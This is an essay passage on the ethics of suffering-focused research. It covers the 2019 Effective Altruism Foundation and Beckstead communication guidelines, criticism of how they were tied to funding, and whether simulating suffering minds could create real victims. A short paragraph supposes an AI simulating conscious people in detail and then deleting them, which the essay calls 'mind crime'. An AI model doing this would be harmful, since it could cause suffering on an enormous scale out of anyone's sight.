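Some people who give great weight to suffering think the future will probably contain more bad than good. Most people want humanity to have a future and would be appalled by anyone who tried to prevent one. The Effective Altruism Foundation and its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), wrote their 2019 guidelines mainly with this conflict in mind.

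Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to avoid leaving readers with the thought of causing human extinction, treat opposing views fairly, promote compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. The requests covered everything from academic papers to social media posts.

They were most worried about people who combine three beliefs: that the future will contain more bad than good, that one should always do whatever seems best by one's own calculation, even against ordinary morality and nearly everyone else's judgement, and that one should take ideas literally and act on them. The foundation already argued against acting alone on such calculations, and it valued taking ideas seriously, so it decided to do less to promote pessimism about the future. It recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future might be overall, and suggested circulating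 riskier theoretical texts privately.

Its reasons were partly moral and partly strategic. Violence and sabotage violate people's rights. An attempt to cause extinction would also very likely fail or backfire, and could easily increase suffering. Other researchers would stop trusting the field, whereas a reputation for cooperation would attract donors and talented recruits and lead to joint retreats with alignment researchers. Under the guidelines, anyone who carried out or advocated serious, plainly wrongful violence was therefore unwelcome in the community.

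Nick Beckstead, who worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, wrote a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), for people who focus on extinction. Its endorsers included 80,000 Hours, Bostrom and MacAskill. Beckstead asked writers to acknowledge that humanity might survive into a future with terrible suffering, and to state assumptions that others might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average. Where the audience was receptive, they could also mention ways to reduce astronomical harms. Under both documents, writers should choose honesty if it conflicts with cooperation.

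The foundation's requests were more demanding than Beckstead's. Beckstead mostly asked people to add something to their writing, while the foundation asked them to play down a conclusion that some of them believed. An author could follow the foundation's advice by explaining how to prevent conflict between AI systems and never mentioning that they expect the future to be bad on balance. Readers would then not know which values shaped the author's priorities. Beckstead's request to state contested assumptions would work well for both sides. An author who gives suffering fifty times the weight of happiness can say so in one sentence and add that this is no argument for extinction. Openness need not drive away allies, since, as Ajantaival points out, people can want to prevent s-risks because of duties or virtues as well as consequences.

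The way the organisations introduced the guidelines also drew criticism. Knutsson (2019), who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, objected that both documents were private and that the foundation received a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy around the same time. Beckstead was one of the grant's investigators. Knutsson says a manager at the foundation told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He also says the manager asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a philosophy paper a journal had already accepted. He later asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and neither answered the question.

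In a discussion of Knutsson's essay, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, a commenter called the criticism petty and thought it reasonable to ask writers not to encourage people to end the world. The commenter also complained that Knutsson hadn't given those he accused a chance to reply. In July 2019, before he published the essay, Knutsson had criticised the guidelines to the people who wrote them, but he sent his written questions about the grant only after publication.

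In its review of 2019, the foundation said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it mentioned the grant in that context. This supports part of his account but doesn't show that the money was conditional on the guidelines. The foundation also admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk later extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022, after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy.

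Asking people not to inspire violence is easy to defend, and so is a colleague's advice about wording. But advice is harder to refuse when it comes from someone who may influence a researcher's next grant. An organisation with such influence should publish its rules from the start and disclose any ties to funding, so that readers can judge whether researchers are leaving something out.

### Could the research itself create victims?

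In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for wrongs done to minds inside a computer. An AI might simulate people in great detail to learn how they think, then delete them. If the simulated people were conscious, the AI could hurt or kill enormous numbers of them without affecting anyone outside the computer. A researcher who simulated a tormented mind to study s-risks might commit the same wrong on a small scale.

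Written scenarios and simple models don't raise this problem, because nothing in them could feel the pain they describe. A bargaining model may record a victim's loss as −100, but the computer processes that number like any other.

The worry begins when a program reproduces the processes that might give rise to feeling. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* that machine consciousness is possible only if substrate neutrality is true, at least to some degree. This is the view that things can be conscious whatever they are made of. If it is true, a program that copied everything relevant in a human brain might feel pain as a human does. People who think that only living things can be conscious would say that a simulated brain feels no pain, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet.

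Language models are harder to classify. Suppose a team tests for spite by telling one model to play a torturer and another to play the victim. Fernandez and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing AI systems were probably not conscious, but said nobody had a reliable way to tell. If the experiment measures only what the torturer does, the team can avoid the question by replacing the victim with a short program that gives fixed replies.

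Repetition makes even a small chance of consciousness more serious. Suppose a team runs a detailed simulation 10,000 times, each run contains an hour of apparent agony, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulation can feel. (The numbers are invented.) The expected harm is

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 hours of agony.

Presumably either all the runs would involve feeling or none would, so the team would be taking a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000 hours of agony, which is more than a year. The team couldn't ask for the victim's consent, because the victim would not exist until the run began.

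In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wanted the ban refined as people learned more, and allowed that it might end earlier or last longer. Fernandez and colleagues cite his work in favour of prevention, but their main recommendation is narrower, that nobody should intentionally build conscious AI. Metzinger's ban would apply to a team that copied a brain to study its suffering if the team knew the copy might be conscious, even if it said it only wanted accurate predictions.

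| Method | Could it contain a mind that suffers? | Under Metzinger's moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | No | Allowed |
| Simple bargaining model | No | Allowed |
| Language model playing a victim | Probably not in 2024, but nobody can test for it reliably | Depends on how much risk counts as "knowingly" |
| Detailed simulation of a brain in pain | Possibly, if substrate neutrality is true | Forbidden |

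The word "knowingly" weakens the ban, because a company could escape it by never investigating whether its systems might be conscious, unless regulators judged the company by what it should have known. A ban might also encourage secrecy. Fernandez and colleagues cite VanRullen, who favours public funding for research on AI consciousness. He worries that if a private company creates a conscious system first, it may suppress the evidence to avoid regulation. Others hope that conscious AI would be safer or understand human values better, though Fernandez and colleagues consider these benefits speculative.

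S-risk researchers would lose very little under a moratorium on simulating victims in detail, because they can trace pathways to extreme suffering, estimate probabilities and design safer ways for AI systems to bargain without such simulations.
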